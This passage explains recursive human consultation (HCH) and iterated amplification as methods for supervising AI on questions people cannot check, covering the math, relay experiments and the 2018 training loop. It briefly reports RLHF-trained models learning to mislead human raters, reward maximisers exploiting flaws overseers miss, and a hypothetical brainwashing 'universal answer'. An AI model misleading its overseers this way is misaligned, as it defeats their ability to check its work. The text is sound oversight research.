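# Recursive human consultation and its approximation by learned predictors of human answers

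## Background: answers that no one person can check

Recursive human consultation is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions too large for any one person to answer or check. A person who receives such a question splits it into smaller ones and hands those to copies of themselves, who may split them again. The person then uses the copies' answers to write their own. The proposal defines a good answer as the output of this whole process. Nobody can run the process with real people at the necessary size, so practical versions replace the person with a machine-learning model trained to predict what the person would say. The central difficulty is keeping the answers good after this replacement.

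### Where human answers and ratings run out

A learning system needs a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones. Occasionally a program can supply it, as when the rules of Go determine who won. For most useful tasks, people have to supply it, either by doing the task themselves or by rating the system's attempts. Christiano (2016) pointed out in *How common is imitation?* that the first method is more common than it looks: object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems copy translators. The second method underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs that score well. Both methods depend on people who can supervise reliably, as Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observed in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*.

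That assumption fails for tasks that *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes as "beyond human scale". One example is a hundred-page design document with a short question about the largest risks in implementing the design. To demonstrate a good answer, somebody would have to absorb all hundred pages and know enough engineering, finance and law to see what is wrong with them. Rating answers is hardly easier, because a rater who compares two lists of risks cannot tell that both omit the worst one without having already found it. Waiting to see how the project turns out would settle the matter, but for a public transit system, another of the paper's examples, each new data point takes ten years to arrive.

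*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives four reasons for wrong human answers: lack of expertise, limited capacity, cognitive and ethical bias, and questions whose right answer depends on the practices of a particular community.

Another weakness of ratings is that training optimizes for whatever the raters happen to like. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people roughly 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to hard questions and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF did not make the model better at either task, but it made wrong outputs harder to catch. The raters' false positive rate rose by 24.1% on the questions and by 18.3% on the programs. More patient raters might have done better, but expertise does not clearly solve the problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos,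 some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, even though one person can easily review a teaching video. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied on length, formality and the number of citations, and grew more tolerant of speculation over time, although the study's heavy workload probably made that drift worse.

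Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call the worst cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. These are tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks.

In mathematics, a program can do part of the checking. In September 2026 OpenAI published a 166-page proof, drafted by one of its models, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians interviewed in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found the manuscript almost unreadable. They believed the result anyway, because the accompanying code compiled in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. People still had to work out what the code had proved. According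 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the code did not match the written paper, though Hansen thought the code itself was sound.

Five physicists met a similar problem when they reviewed a later OpenAI result on Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the claim, and that they had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. (The result's significance is disputed. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critic's blog post, calls the announcement a publicity stunt.) A design document comes with no Lean code, so checking it depends entirely on human judgement.

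### Splitting the question

The remedy is to divide the question among several people, so that nobody has to read all hundred pages of the design document. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two transit designs. The person in charge asks which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost is split into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the one about construction is split into finding comparable projects and judging how this project differs from them. The splitting continues until somebody can answer each question from a page or two. At each level, a person then combines the answers to the smaller questions into an answer to the larger one. This takes value judgements as well as facts, since somebody has to decide how much extra waiting time a cheaper line is worth.

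All this assumes that a person who coordinates several helpers can do better than one helper alone. The improvement can be small and the procedure inefficient, as long as the subanswers help at all. In support, Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform any individual in them. They acknowledge that their own experiments don't test the assumption, because the tasks were small algorithmic puzzles and a hand-written program split them up. Bowkis and colleagues raise a more specific doubt about combining the subanswers. Suppose the subanswers on usefulness, cost and risk all rely on the same traffic forecast. If the forecast is wrong, all three will be wrong, and a person who counts them as separate reasons for confidence will be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues think existing methods have no good solution to this.

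Even if splitting works, there are not enough people to answer all the questions. Suppose people split each question into five, and the splitting goes five levels down. A single top-level question then takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 human answers. At five minutes each, that is about 325 hours, or eight working weeks, for one training example.

Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers to learn the puzzles in the 2018 paper. At five minutes each, ten million answers would take one person more than four hundred working years. Learning only how to split a question and recombine the results took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per puzzle, and one person could produce 24,000 examples in a working year at the same pace. The researchers therefore trained a "human predictor" on the smaller set and used it to produce the rest of the training data. They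 expected realistic tasks to need many more examples than these puzzles, but expected the gap between the two kinds of learning to persist. Human review is already scarce in practice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a case study of one company's push to double its output with AI coding tools, concludes that human attention and judgement have become the bottleneck.

### A person as a probability distribution

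To ask how good a stand-in is, one needs a description of the thing it stands in for. Write H for the person, treated as a stochastic function:

H : questions → Δ(answers)

Here Δ(answers) is the set of probability distributions over possible answers. For a question x, H(x) is a distribution rather than a single answer because the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. H(y | x) is the probability that the answer is y. The human predictor Ĥ ("H-hat", written H′ in the 2018 paper) is a learned function of the same kind. Its probabilities mix two kinds of uncertainty. If Ĥ gives "yes" a probability of one half, the person may be wavering, or may be quite certain of an answer that Ĥ cannot predict.

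Take a question with two answers: does the clause on page 40 put the budget at risk? Let H give "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and let Ĥ give 0.8 and 0.2. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same event, which works out as half the sum of the differences over single answers:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

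In the example this is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. So whatever somebody does with that one answer, replacing H with Ĥ changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.1.

Nobody can compute this distance directly, because the person gives only one answer and the rest of the distribution H(x) stays hidden. Training therefore uses log loss, which needs only that answer. The loss is −ln Ĥ(y | x), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the person's answer y. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223 if the person says "yes" and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.609 if the person says "no", so the average loss is 0.9 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 1.609 ≈ 0.362.

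A perfect predictor, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, would still have an average log loss of about 0.325, the minimum possible, because the person is not fully predictable. The excess of 0.037 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Ĥ from H. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half that excess, here about 0.135, and the true distance of 0.1 is within this bound. A predictor whose log loss on a question equals the minimum therefore matches the person exactly on that question. But the minimum depends on how erratic the person is, which is also unknown, so a loss of 0.362 could equally come from a perfect predictor of a somewhat less consistent person.

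The two measures penalize errors on rare answers very differently. A predictor that put all its weight on "yes" would also be at distance 0.1 from H, but its log loss would be infinite the first time the person said "no". Log loss penalizes a predictor much less for adding answers that the person would never give. If Ĥ gives a disastrous answer of this kind a probability of 0.01 and otherwise keeps the person's proportions, the extra loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 per question, which is easy to overlook in a training curve.

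### Imitation and reward

Training by imitation lowers the log loss on answers that people actually gave, and would reach Ĥ = H if it succeeded perfectly. In training by reward, the model produces an answer, a person or a learned model of the person scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If this succeeded perfectly, the model would give the highest-scoring answer, whether or not anyone would have written it.

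Suppose a person would write report A seven times in ten and report B three times in ten, and would never think of report C but would score it above both. A perfect imitator of this person writes A and B in those proportions, while a perfect reward maximiser writes C every time. Maximising reward is attractive because C may contain an insight that the person could recognise but not produce. But C may instead have a flaw that the person cannot see, as with the outputs that Wen and colleagues studied.

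A perfect copy of a person never does anything the person would not do, which makes imitation look safer, but an imperfect copy might. Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; in the other 5% the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. If the aim is to maximise the chance that robot and person do the same thing, the robot should fail every time, because failing matches the person 5% of the time and stacking slowly never does. The user, however, wants the robot to stack the blocks successfully, even if slowly. The example is artificial, but it shows that "imitate the person" is an incomplete instruction for a system that cannot match the person, because the result depends on which measure of closeness the training uses. In *Imitation Learning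 is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten human extinction.

The two main schemes for approximating recursive consultation differ in whether they train by imitation or by reward. Christiano and colleagues tested a version of iterated amplification that trains by imitation, though they suspected that many important applications would use reward. Debate has two models argue before a judge and rewards the winner.

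### Three things to keep apart

A consultation tree has the question about the design document at the top, its subquestions beneath it, and their subquestions beneath them. "The tree's answer" could mean the answer given by any of three different objects.

In the **ideal tree**, the real person H answers at every point. Its unlimited form is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". No one can run it, but it defines what the other two should approximate.

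The **predicted tree** uses the same rules for asking and combining, but each answer is a draw from Ĥ. A computer can run it if the tree is small enough. A tree with five subquestions per question and five levels requires 3,906 calls to the predictor, and Ĥ can depart from H on any of them.

The **distilled model** is a single model M, trained to give the final answer in one step. It need not ask subquestions, even internally. Christiano and colleagues expect that such a model may learn to treat a problem as a whole, in a way quite unlike the decomposition that produced its training data. They consider this an advantage because solving the pieces separately is often inefficient.

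Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so for any top-level question

TV(M, ideal tree) ≤ TV(M, predicted tree) + TV(predicted tree, ideal tree)

where each name stands for the distribution of final answers. Developers can estimate the first term on the right by running the predicted tree on a sample of modest questions and comparing its answers with M's. If that term is zero, M has copied the predicted tree exactly, including every mistake that the tree inherits from Ĥ. The second term is out of reach of any such test, because measuring it would require the answers of the ideal tree. Any estimate of it has to come from reasoning about how errors on single questions combine.

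## The ideal computation: a person consulting copies of themselves

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in January 2016) defines HCH. A person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best precise specification he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems. He also defined versions that a real learning algorithm could run.

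### The definition as a recursion

Write H[F](x) for the distribution of the person's answers to question x when the person may put questions to a machine F. HCH is then a machine F that satisfies

F(x) = H[F](x) for every question x

This is a condition on the machine, and it gives no way of computing the answers. A depth limit turns it into a procedure:

HCH₀(x) = H(x)

HCHₙ(x) = H[HCHₙ₋₁](x)

At depth 0 the person answers alone. At depth 1 the person can consult people who answer alone, at depth 2 the person can consult people at depth 1, and so on.

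Counting prime numbers shows how much this can achieve with very simple steps. Suppose somebody wants to know how many primes have exactly 100 digits when written in binary. Let s be a string of binary digits, and let N(s) be the answer to "how many 100-bit primes begin with s?" A person who receives this question for a string shorter than 100 digits asks one copy about s0 (the string s with a 0 added at the end) and another copy about s1, and adds their answers. A person who receives a full string of 100 digits checks whether that number is prime:

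N(s) = N(s0) + N(s1), if s has fewer than 100 digits

N(s) = 1 if s is prime and 0 if it is not, if s has 100 digits

The top-level question is N(1), because every 100-bit number begins with 1. The 4-bit version can be worked by hand. The candidates are the numbers from 8 to 15, of which only 11 (1011 in binary) and 13 (1101) are prime. So N(10) = 1, N(11) = 1 and N(1) = 2. The work takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 people.

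The 100-bit version takes 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 people, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Each of them does one addition or tests one number. A person testing a thirty-digit number can split that task too, by asking copies to look for divisors in different ranges. The prime number theorem, which estimates how common primes are, gives a total of about 9.2 × 10²⁷ primes. The tree would give the exact figure, although each person in it sees at most one string and two counts.

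### When the recursion ends

In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion could stop. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh must do the same, and so must the Hugh he consults. If the real Hugh answers directly, he never uses the machine.

Hugh can avoid this problem by answering the questions he can and splitting those that are too complicated, as another commenter, Vaniver, suggested. Given a mathematical conjecture, Hugh might ask for three lemmas that would let him prove it. The copy who receives the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and the copy who receives one of those might see a proof. Hugh can attach to each question the list of questions that led to it, to avoid going in circles where A depends on B, B on C and C on A. A copy can also report being stuck.

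In the prime-counting tree, the questions must run out because each subquestion concerns a string one digit longer, and no string exceeds 100 digits. More generally, if every chain of subquestions from a question x eventually reaches one the person answers alone, whatever answers come back along the way, then HCH has exactly one distribution of answers to x. The people at the ends of the chains don't use the machine, so every F that satisfies the equation gives the same distribution for their answers. The people one step up depend only on those answers, so the same is true of them, and so on up to x. If the longest chain has 99 steps, as in the prime-counting tree, any depth limit of 99 or more gives the same result.

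If the questions don't keep getting smaller, the equation can have several solutions, known as fixed points. If Hugh passes x to the machine and repeats the reply, the equation becomes F(x) = F(x), which holds whatever the machine answers. There can also be several solutions when Hugh uses the machine more sensibly. Suppose he answers a yes-or-no question by asking three copies the same question and going with the majority. If each copy independently answers "yes" with probability p, Hugh answers "yes" with probability 3p² − 2p³. A fixed point requires p = 3p² − 2p³, which holds for p = 0, ½ and 1. A machine that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" therefore both satisfy the definition.

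With a depth limit, what the person would say alone determines which of these solutions the process approaches. If Hugh on his own says "yes" with probability 0.6, the probability rises to 0.648 at depth 1 and 0.716 at depth 2, and approaches 1 as the depth grows. If he starts at 0.4, the probability falls towards 0.

A commenter called cousin_it raised the more worrying possibility that HCH might return a "universal answer", a message that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into giving it as his own answer. Every copy returns the message because every copy has received it, so the equation holds. HCH might also be irrationally convinced of something, such as the existence of God, and believe that nobody can communicate the proof. Since any practical system would only approximate HCH, cousin_it asked whether the approximation would reach the right fixed point.

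Christiano agreed that H alone does not determine HCH when the chains of questions may never end. He said that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

A depth limit excludes a message that exists only because every copy passes it on, since a copy at the bottom would have to write it without consulting anyone. It does not exclude a persuasive message that some copy writes itself and that then spreads up the tree. The limit also protects only a system that builds its answers from the bottom up. A model trained only to satisfy the equation could converge to any of its solutions.

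### What the person can ask, and how often

The definition leaves open how Hugh and his copies communicate. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking into small pieces of work, sets out the options in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. In its taxonomy, H is a worker with 15 minutes, and f(x, n) is a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls to H. HCH is the limiting case where n is unbounded. Ought wanted finite versions because it hoped for a guarantee that some finite amount of work would be enough for any achievable quality of solution.

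In the simplest arrangement, weak HCH, each consultation consists of one question and one answer. Someone who needs 351 × 5019 might ask three copies for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019 to get 1,761,669. If the second figure looks odd, the person cannot ask the copy who produced it how they calculated it. They can ask a new copy, but that copy has to start again with only what the person writes in the new question.

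In strong HCH, the person can hold a conversation with a copy. The person creates the copy, receives a pointer to it (a label that stands for the copy), and can send it a series of messages. Each reply comes with a pointer to the copy's new state. The old pointers still work, so the person can return to the copy as it was before the last message and ask something different. A message to one copy can also contain a pointer to another, so the recipient can question that other copy about its work. Real people cannot return to an earlier state of mind, so Ought suggested giving each message to a fresh worker along with the written record of the conversation. The fresh worker doesn't have access to anything the previous one thought but did not write down.

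Pointers can also stand for data. A question containing a list of a million items would be too long for anyone to read, so the tree could not sort such a list without pointers. With them, a copy receives a short message in which a label stands for the list, and can pass the label on unopened or open part of the list. Ought observed that recursion and pointers together make the system computationally universal, because each worker could carry out one step of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. This removes one possible limit on HCH, but it doesn't help much with the design document from the introduction. No one knows a program that finds the largest risks in a transit plan, so the people in the tree would have to invent one.

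A budget limits the total number of calls instead of the depth. The person tells each copy how many calls it may use, and the copy reports how many it used. This lets the person give most of the calls to the hardest branch, whereas a depth limit is the same for every branch. On the prime-counting question, a budget of 1,023 calls covers nine rounds of even splitting, after which the copies have to estimate.

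Ought acknowledged that in all these versions, a mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong. Mistakes lower down can also do damage if the people who use the results are careless. Ought suggested keeping every worksheet open, so that a later worker could correct an old answer and the system would mark everything that relied on it as out of date. It also proposed a command that turns the entire tree into data for other copies to inspect, in case every step looks reasonable by itself but the whole still goes wrong. It conceded that this might not work, because people who each see a small part of a large computation may struggle to reason about it for the same reasons that they struggle to solve large problems in small parts.

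### One person thinking for a long time

Supporters often explain the appeal of HCH by comparing it to one person thinking for a very long time. They give the example of choosing where to buy a house. With 100 possible cities, 20 neighbourhoods in each and 20 features, such as safety and price, there are 40,000 judgements to make. Someone with decades to spare could make them one by one. In HCH, one copy judges the safety of one neighbourhood, another combines the judgements about that neighbourhood, and further copies compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one is left.

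The two processes have more in common than they seem to. A person who thinks for decades also breaks the problem into pieces, works on one at a time, and uses what they learned from it to choose the next. Hugh can choose his questions the same way, because he can wait for one answer before asking the next question.

But the lone thinker remembers her earlier work, while each copy in the tree starts afresh. By the five-hundredth neighbourhood, she may have discovered that she cares more about quiet than about price, and may want to reconsider the first. What a copy learns reaches the others only if it writes the lesson down and somebody passes it on. So the comparison assumes that short written messages can replace a long memory. Some supporters treat the comparison only as an intuition and make a weaker claim, that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. The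 lone thinker is also an imperfect standard, since a person who somehow thought for 10,000 years might not keep their original values.

In the comments on the 2016 definition, cousin_it proposed a test case for what a tree of realistic size could do. The tree has ten levels, and each person has one day and can make ten queries to the next level. That comes to 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but he added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

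cousin_it was not persuaded, because one day is too short to become fluent even in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day for the people at different levels. He didn't reply in that thread. A supporter could say that no single copy needs to be fluent, since it can ask others to do the calculus. Even so, somebody would have to realise that a question about gravity has an answer in the geometry of space and time, and would have one day to do it, working from other people's summaries. Nobody has explained how that day would go.

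### The dispute over splitting questions

Critics of HCH accept that some work divides well, as when assembly lines divide the making of a car or markets divide the production of most goods. But they argue that HCH requires much more, because the people in the tree have to split nearly every hard question, then its subquestions, and so on. One important subquestion that they cannot split may spoil the answer.

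The critics' main evidence is that bureaucracies do badly even though most people in them mean well. They say this is because people rarely find clean ways to divide work that nobody has divided before. In a team of ten engineers, for example, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, or to find out that the customer needs something slightly different. The engineers therefore spend much of their time explaining things to each other, until they all understand much of the project. If a hundred people replaced them and each spent a tenth of the time, nobody would understand enough to notice that the laser problem was best solved by changing the software.

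Supporters reply that a hundred copies of one person differ from a hundred employees because the copies all want the same thing, and economists usually explain the inefficiency of organisations by conflicts of interest. Critics answer that people with the same aims still lack information about each other's situations. They point to a shared house whose members spent hours every week of the early pandemic negotiating rules. The housemates then agreed to pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiation stopped. They had trusted each other to be honest all along, but had lacked a quick way to weigh one person's plans against another person's risk.

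Once somebody has worked out a good procedure for dividing questions and reporting results, every copy can use it, whereas a company has to train its employees one at a time. Critics accept this advantage, but say that if HCH depends on it, researchers should test such procedures on people.

The ideal tree also has unlimited labour, and supporters would use nearly all of it for checking. The person at the top could send the whole question to many teams instead of splitting it, and the teams would try different approaches and criticise each other's work, as scientists do. This deals with many ordinary mistakes. It does less about considerations that nobody in the tree has thought of, because nothing in the final answer shows that they are missing. It also doesn't help someone who can't tell a real expert from a convincing fraud, because that person is no better at judging a copy's opinion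 about which is which. If the original question doesn't express what the asker wants, the teams may all answer the wrong question despite their checking.

Supporters also reply that a cautious person who finds a question too hard would say so, and that a tree of such people would return an honest "we don't know" with some useful suggestions. HCH would then be less useful but not dangerous. This hope is reasonable when people can tell that a question is too hard for them, but the critics' hardest cases are ones where people don't realize it.

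No existing organisation consists of copies of one person, so the track record of companies cannot settle how well one would work. Experiments can at least show what happens when ordinary people have little time and each sees only a small part of a problem.

### Programming in relay

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, describe an experiment that ran from September to November 2018 with the help of Ought. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes and write code, then handed both to a new player who had seen none of the earlier work. The relay ended when a player produced the answer that the website accepted.

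The 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The low solve rate is weak evidence that a relay does worse than one person, because many attempts stopped before a single programmer would necessarily have finished. The problems received an average of 72 minutes each, and 15 of them had chains of five players or fewer.

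The longest chain is stronger evidence of a problem with the method. Its 41 players worked on one problem for ten minutes each, nearly seven hours in total, and made substantial progress. But one line of their code was still wrong when the last player finished. The program was complicated enough that a newcomer had little chance of finding the mistake in ten minutes.

One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read it. That player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players began to label their notes and cross out dead ends so others would know what to skip. Inexperienced players might well have improved with practice.

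The experiment only partly tested HCH because the players worked in a chain, each improving on the last player's attempt, which Ought's taxonomy calls iteration. Every player could see the whole problem, whereas a tree would have given them separate subquestions. Goldhaber, who led the project, concluded little about the larger question, since the difficulty might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

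### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) came closer to a tree in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. They then defended the claim, true or false, with subclaims and short quotations from the review. A different expert added quotations against each step. Each judge saw only one step, and might have to estimate how likely a subclaim was given its quotations, or how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

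The procedure accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step of its argument. At least four people judged each step, and Ought compared a chosen percentile of their estimates with a chosen threshold. The main analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements.

The judges had no useful prior knowledge. When they saw only the claims, they guessed correctly on 20 of 51. The results below use the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%.

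| | Claim alone (depth 0) | Claim and quotations (depth 1) | Claim, subclaims and quotations (depth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all claims judged correctly) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

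Judges who saw a single step could therefore catch some bad arguments. But the accuracies in the table are inflated, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the results depended heavily on these settings. With the median judgement and a threshold of 75%, accuracy at depth 2 fell from 0.69 to 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

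The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 matters most for HCH, which depends on deeper trees doing better. Here the deeper tree accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim, and Ought said the results did not show a significant difference. The depth-2 judges who assessed main claims also had somewhat more text to read than the depth-1 judges. Ought's staff, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and the arguments.

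Ought then examined the nine false claims that the procedure accepted at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that necessary evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the politics were what excited him. He was in fact pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap, because the rules allowed only quotations in reply and no sentence in the review stated what was missing from the argument.

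Critics of problem-splitting expect this kind of failure, where each piece looks sound but the mistake is in how they fit together. Under the same settings, 12 true claims were also rejected, half of them because the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film sound original without calling it original, and a few short quotations cannot convey that. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases and thought rebuttals containing arguments as well as quotations would catch more of the gaps, but it had not yet tried either.

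## Iterated amplification: training a model to replace the tree

HCH requires a machine that imitates the person perfectly. In the post that defined it, Christiano also described three versions that put something buildable in the machine's place:

- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P. Its answer is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A. Its answer is whatever A outputs when it maximises the evaluation of a person who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
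- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a prediction market, in which traders bet on what a person will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

All three definitions are circular in the same way as HCH, because the machine learns from people who are using the machine. Iterated amplification is a training method based on this circularity. The model learns to answer simple questions, people use its answers to work out harder ones, and the model then learns to answer those too.

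### Predicting a person or predicting the tree

"P's prediction of what a person says after consulting HCHᴾ" sounds much like "P's prediction of HCH", but Christiano warned that they are totally different. Write H[F], as before, for the answers of a person who can consult a machine F. Then

HCHᴾ = P's prediction of H[HCHᴾ]

P's prediction of HCH = P's prediction of H[HCH]

A developer can collect a training example for HCHᴾ by giving a person a question and access to the current machine, then recording the person's answer. A training example for predicting HCH would need an answer from HCH, which nobody can run, so P would have to infer from ordinary people's behaviour what an enormous tree of them would conclude. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but to be easier to implement.

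One reason for the worse predictions is P's uncertainty about the person. Suppose Hugh either firmly trusts or firmly distrusts a certain contractor, and P gives each possibility a probability of one half. Three perfect copies of Hugh would all agree, but if P predicts each copy separately, the three predictions agree only a quarter of the time. A predictor of the whole tree could account for everyone in it being the same person.

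*Predicting HCH using expert advice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the separately predicted copies as clones with slightly different psychologies. It suggests that people could work with such clones if P's model of the person is accurate enough to keep the differences small. According to the post, Christiano was optimistic about a tree of such clones and pessimistic about predictions of HCH that account for the correlation.

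Training by reward involves the same choice. In another version of his definition, Christiano compared max-HCHᴬ with a system that maximises the score HCH would give it. He thought the second system was much more likely to act well, but conventional training cannot produce it because nobody can supply HCH's scores.

None of the buildable versions can be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside it. Christiano guessed that max-HCHᴬ could probably match its learner's capability, but that the other two probably could not match the predictor or market inside them. He also thought that a guarded person, who makes little use of answers they don't understand, would get less out of the machine but be more likely to keep the result in line with their own interests.

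### The training loop

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues turned HCHᴾ into an algorithm that involves a person, H, and two models. The first model, X, learns to answer questions and ends up as the distilled model. The second, Ĥ, is the human predictor. It learns only H's part of the work, which is choosing subquestions and combining the answers.

Amplification means that H answers a question with the help of several copies of X. H asks a subquestion, reads X's answer, asks another, and after k subquestions writes a final answer. Distillation means that X trains to give the same final answer in one step. Four processes run at the same time:

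1. The system draws a question Q from a distribution D. H answers it with X's help, and the system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). H wrote the subquestions Q₁ to Qₖ and the final answer A, while X wrote the subanswers A₁ to Aₖ.
2. Ĥ trains on these transcripts. It learns to predict each of H's subquestions, and H's final answer, from whatever came earlier in the transcript.
3. The system draws more questions, and Ĥ answers them with X's help. This time the system keeps only the question and the final answer.
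4. X trains on these pairs (Q, A) by ordinary supervised learning.

Only the first process needs H, and it can run much less often than the third. X never trains on H's answers directly.

In terms of log loss, the predictor's loss on one transcript is

−ln Ĥ(Q₁ | Q) − ln Ĥ(Q₂ | Q, Q₁, A₁) − … − ln Ĥ(A | Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ)

Ĥ has to respond to the subanswers as H would, but it does not have to predict them. The subanswers change as X changes, so Ĥ has to keep training on new transcripts. At the start X answers at random, and Ĥ can learn little from H's responses to those answers about how H would combine good ones. In the 2018 experiments, H returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, so a predictor trained only on early transcripts might have learned mainly to return question marks.

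X and Ĥ also receive different inputs. If the question is about a hundred-page document, X takes in all of it, while H and Ĥ look up small parts as needed.

### One question through two rounds

One of the experimental tasks illustrates the loop. A permutation σ is a rule that sends each number in a set to a number in the same set, with no two sent to the same one. For example, σ might send 1 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 back to 1. The task is to find σ⁵(1), the result of applying σ to 1 five times. The successive results are 5, 3, 8, 2 and 6, so the answer is 6.

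H splits such questions in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To compute σ⁵(1), H asks X for σ²(1), asks X to apply σ² to the result, and then applies σ once more. H can look up a single application of σ and always gets the correct value, but relies on X for both applications of σ².

| Step | Round 1: X answers at random | Round 2: X has learned σ² and σ³ |
|---|---|---|
| H asks X for σ²(1) | 8 | 3 |
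| H asks X for σ² of that number | 4 | 2 |
| H looks up σ of that number | 7 | 6 |
| H's final answer | 7 (wrong) | 6 (right) |

In round 1, the answer to σ⁵(1) is useless as training data. But other questions in the same round ask for σ² or σ³ of some number, and H can answer those with lookups alone. X learns from them, and in round 2 its subanswers to the harder question are correct. The transcript is then (σ⁵(1), σ²(1), 3, σ²(3), 2, σ(2), 6, 6), and X can start to learn the powers from 4 to 7. Each further round doubles the range, so five rounds would cover every power up to 63. (In practice the four processes run continuously and the rounds blur together.)

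Computing σ⁶³(x) with the full tree takes 31 questions, not counting lookups: one about σ⁶³, two about σ³¹, four about σ¹⁵, eight about σ⁷ and sixteen about σ³. The training loop performs one split at a time and relies on X having already learned to answer the smaller questions, so it never builds the full tree.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles, most with up to 64 elements. A short hand-written program took the place of H, so the "human predictor" in these experiments was predicting that program rather than a person.

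| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x go after k applications of σ? | Do half the applications, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is x, in a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
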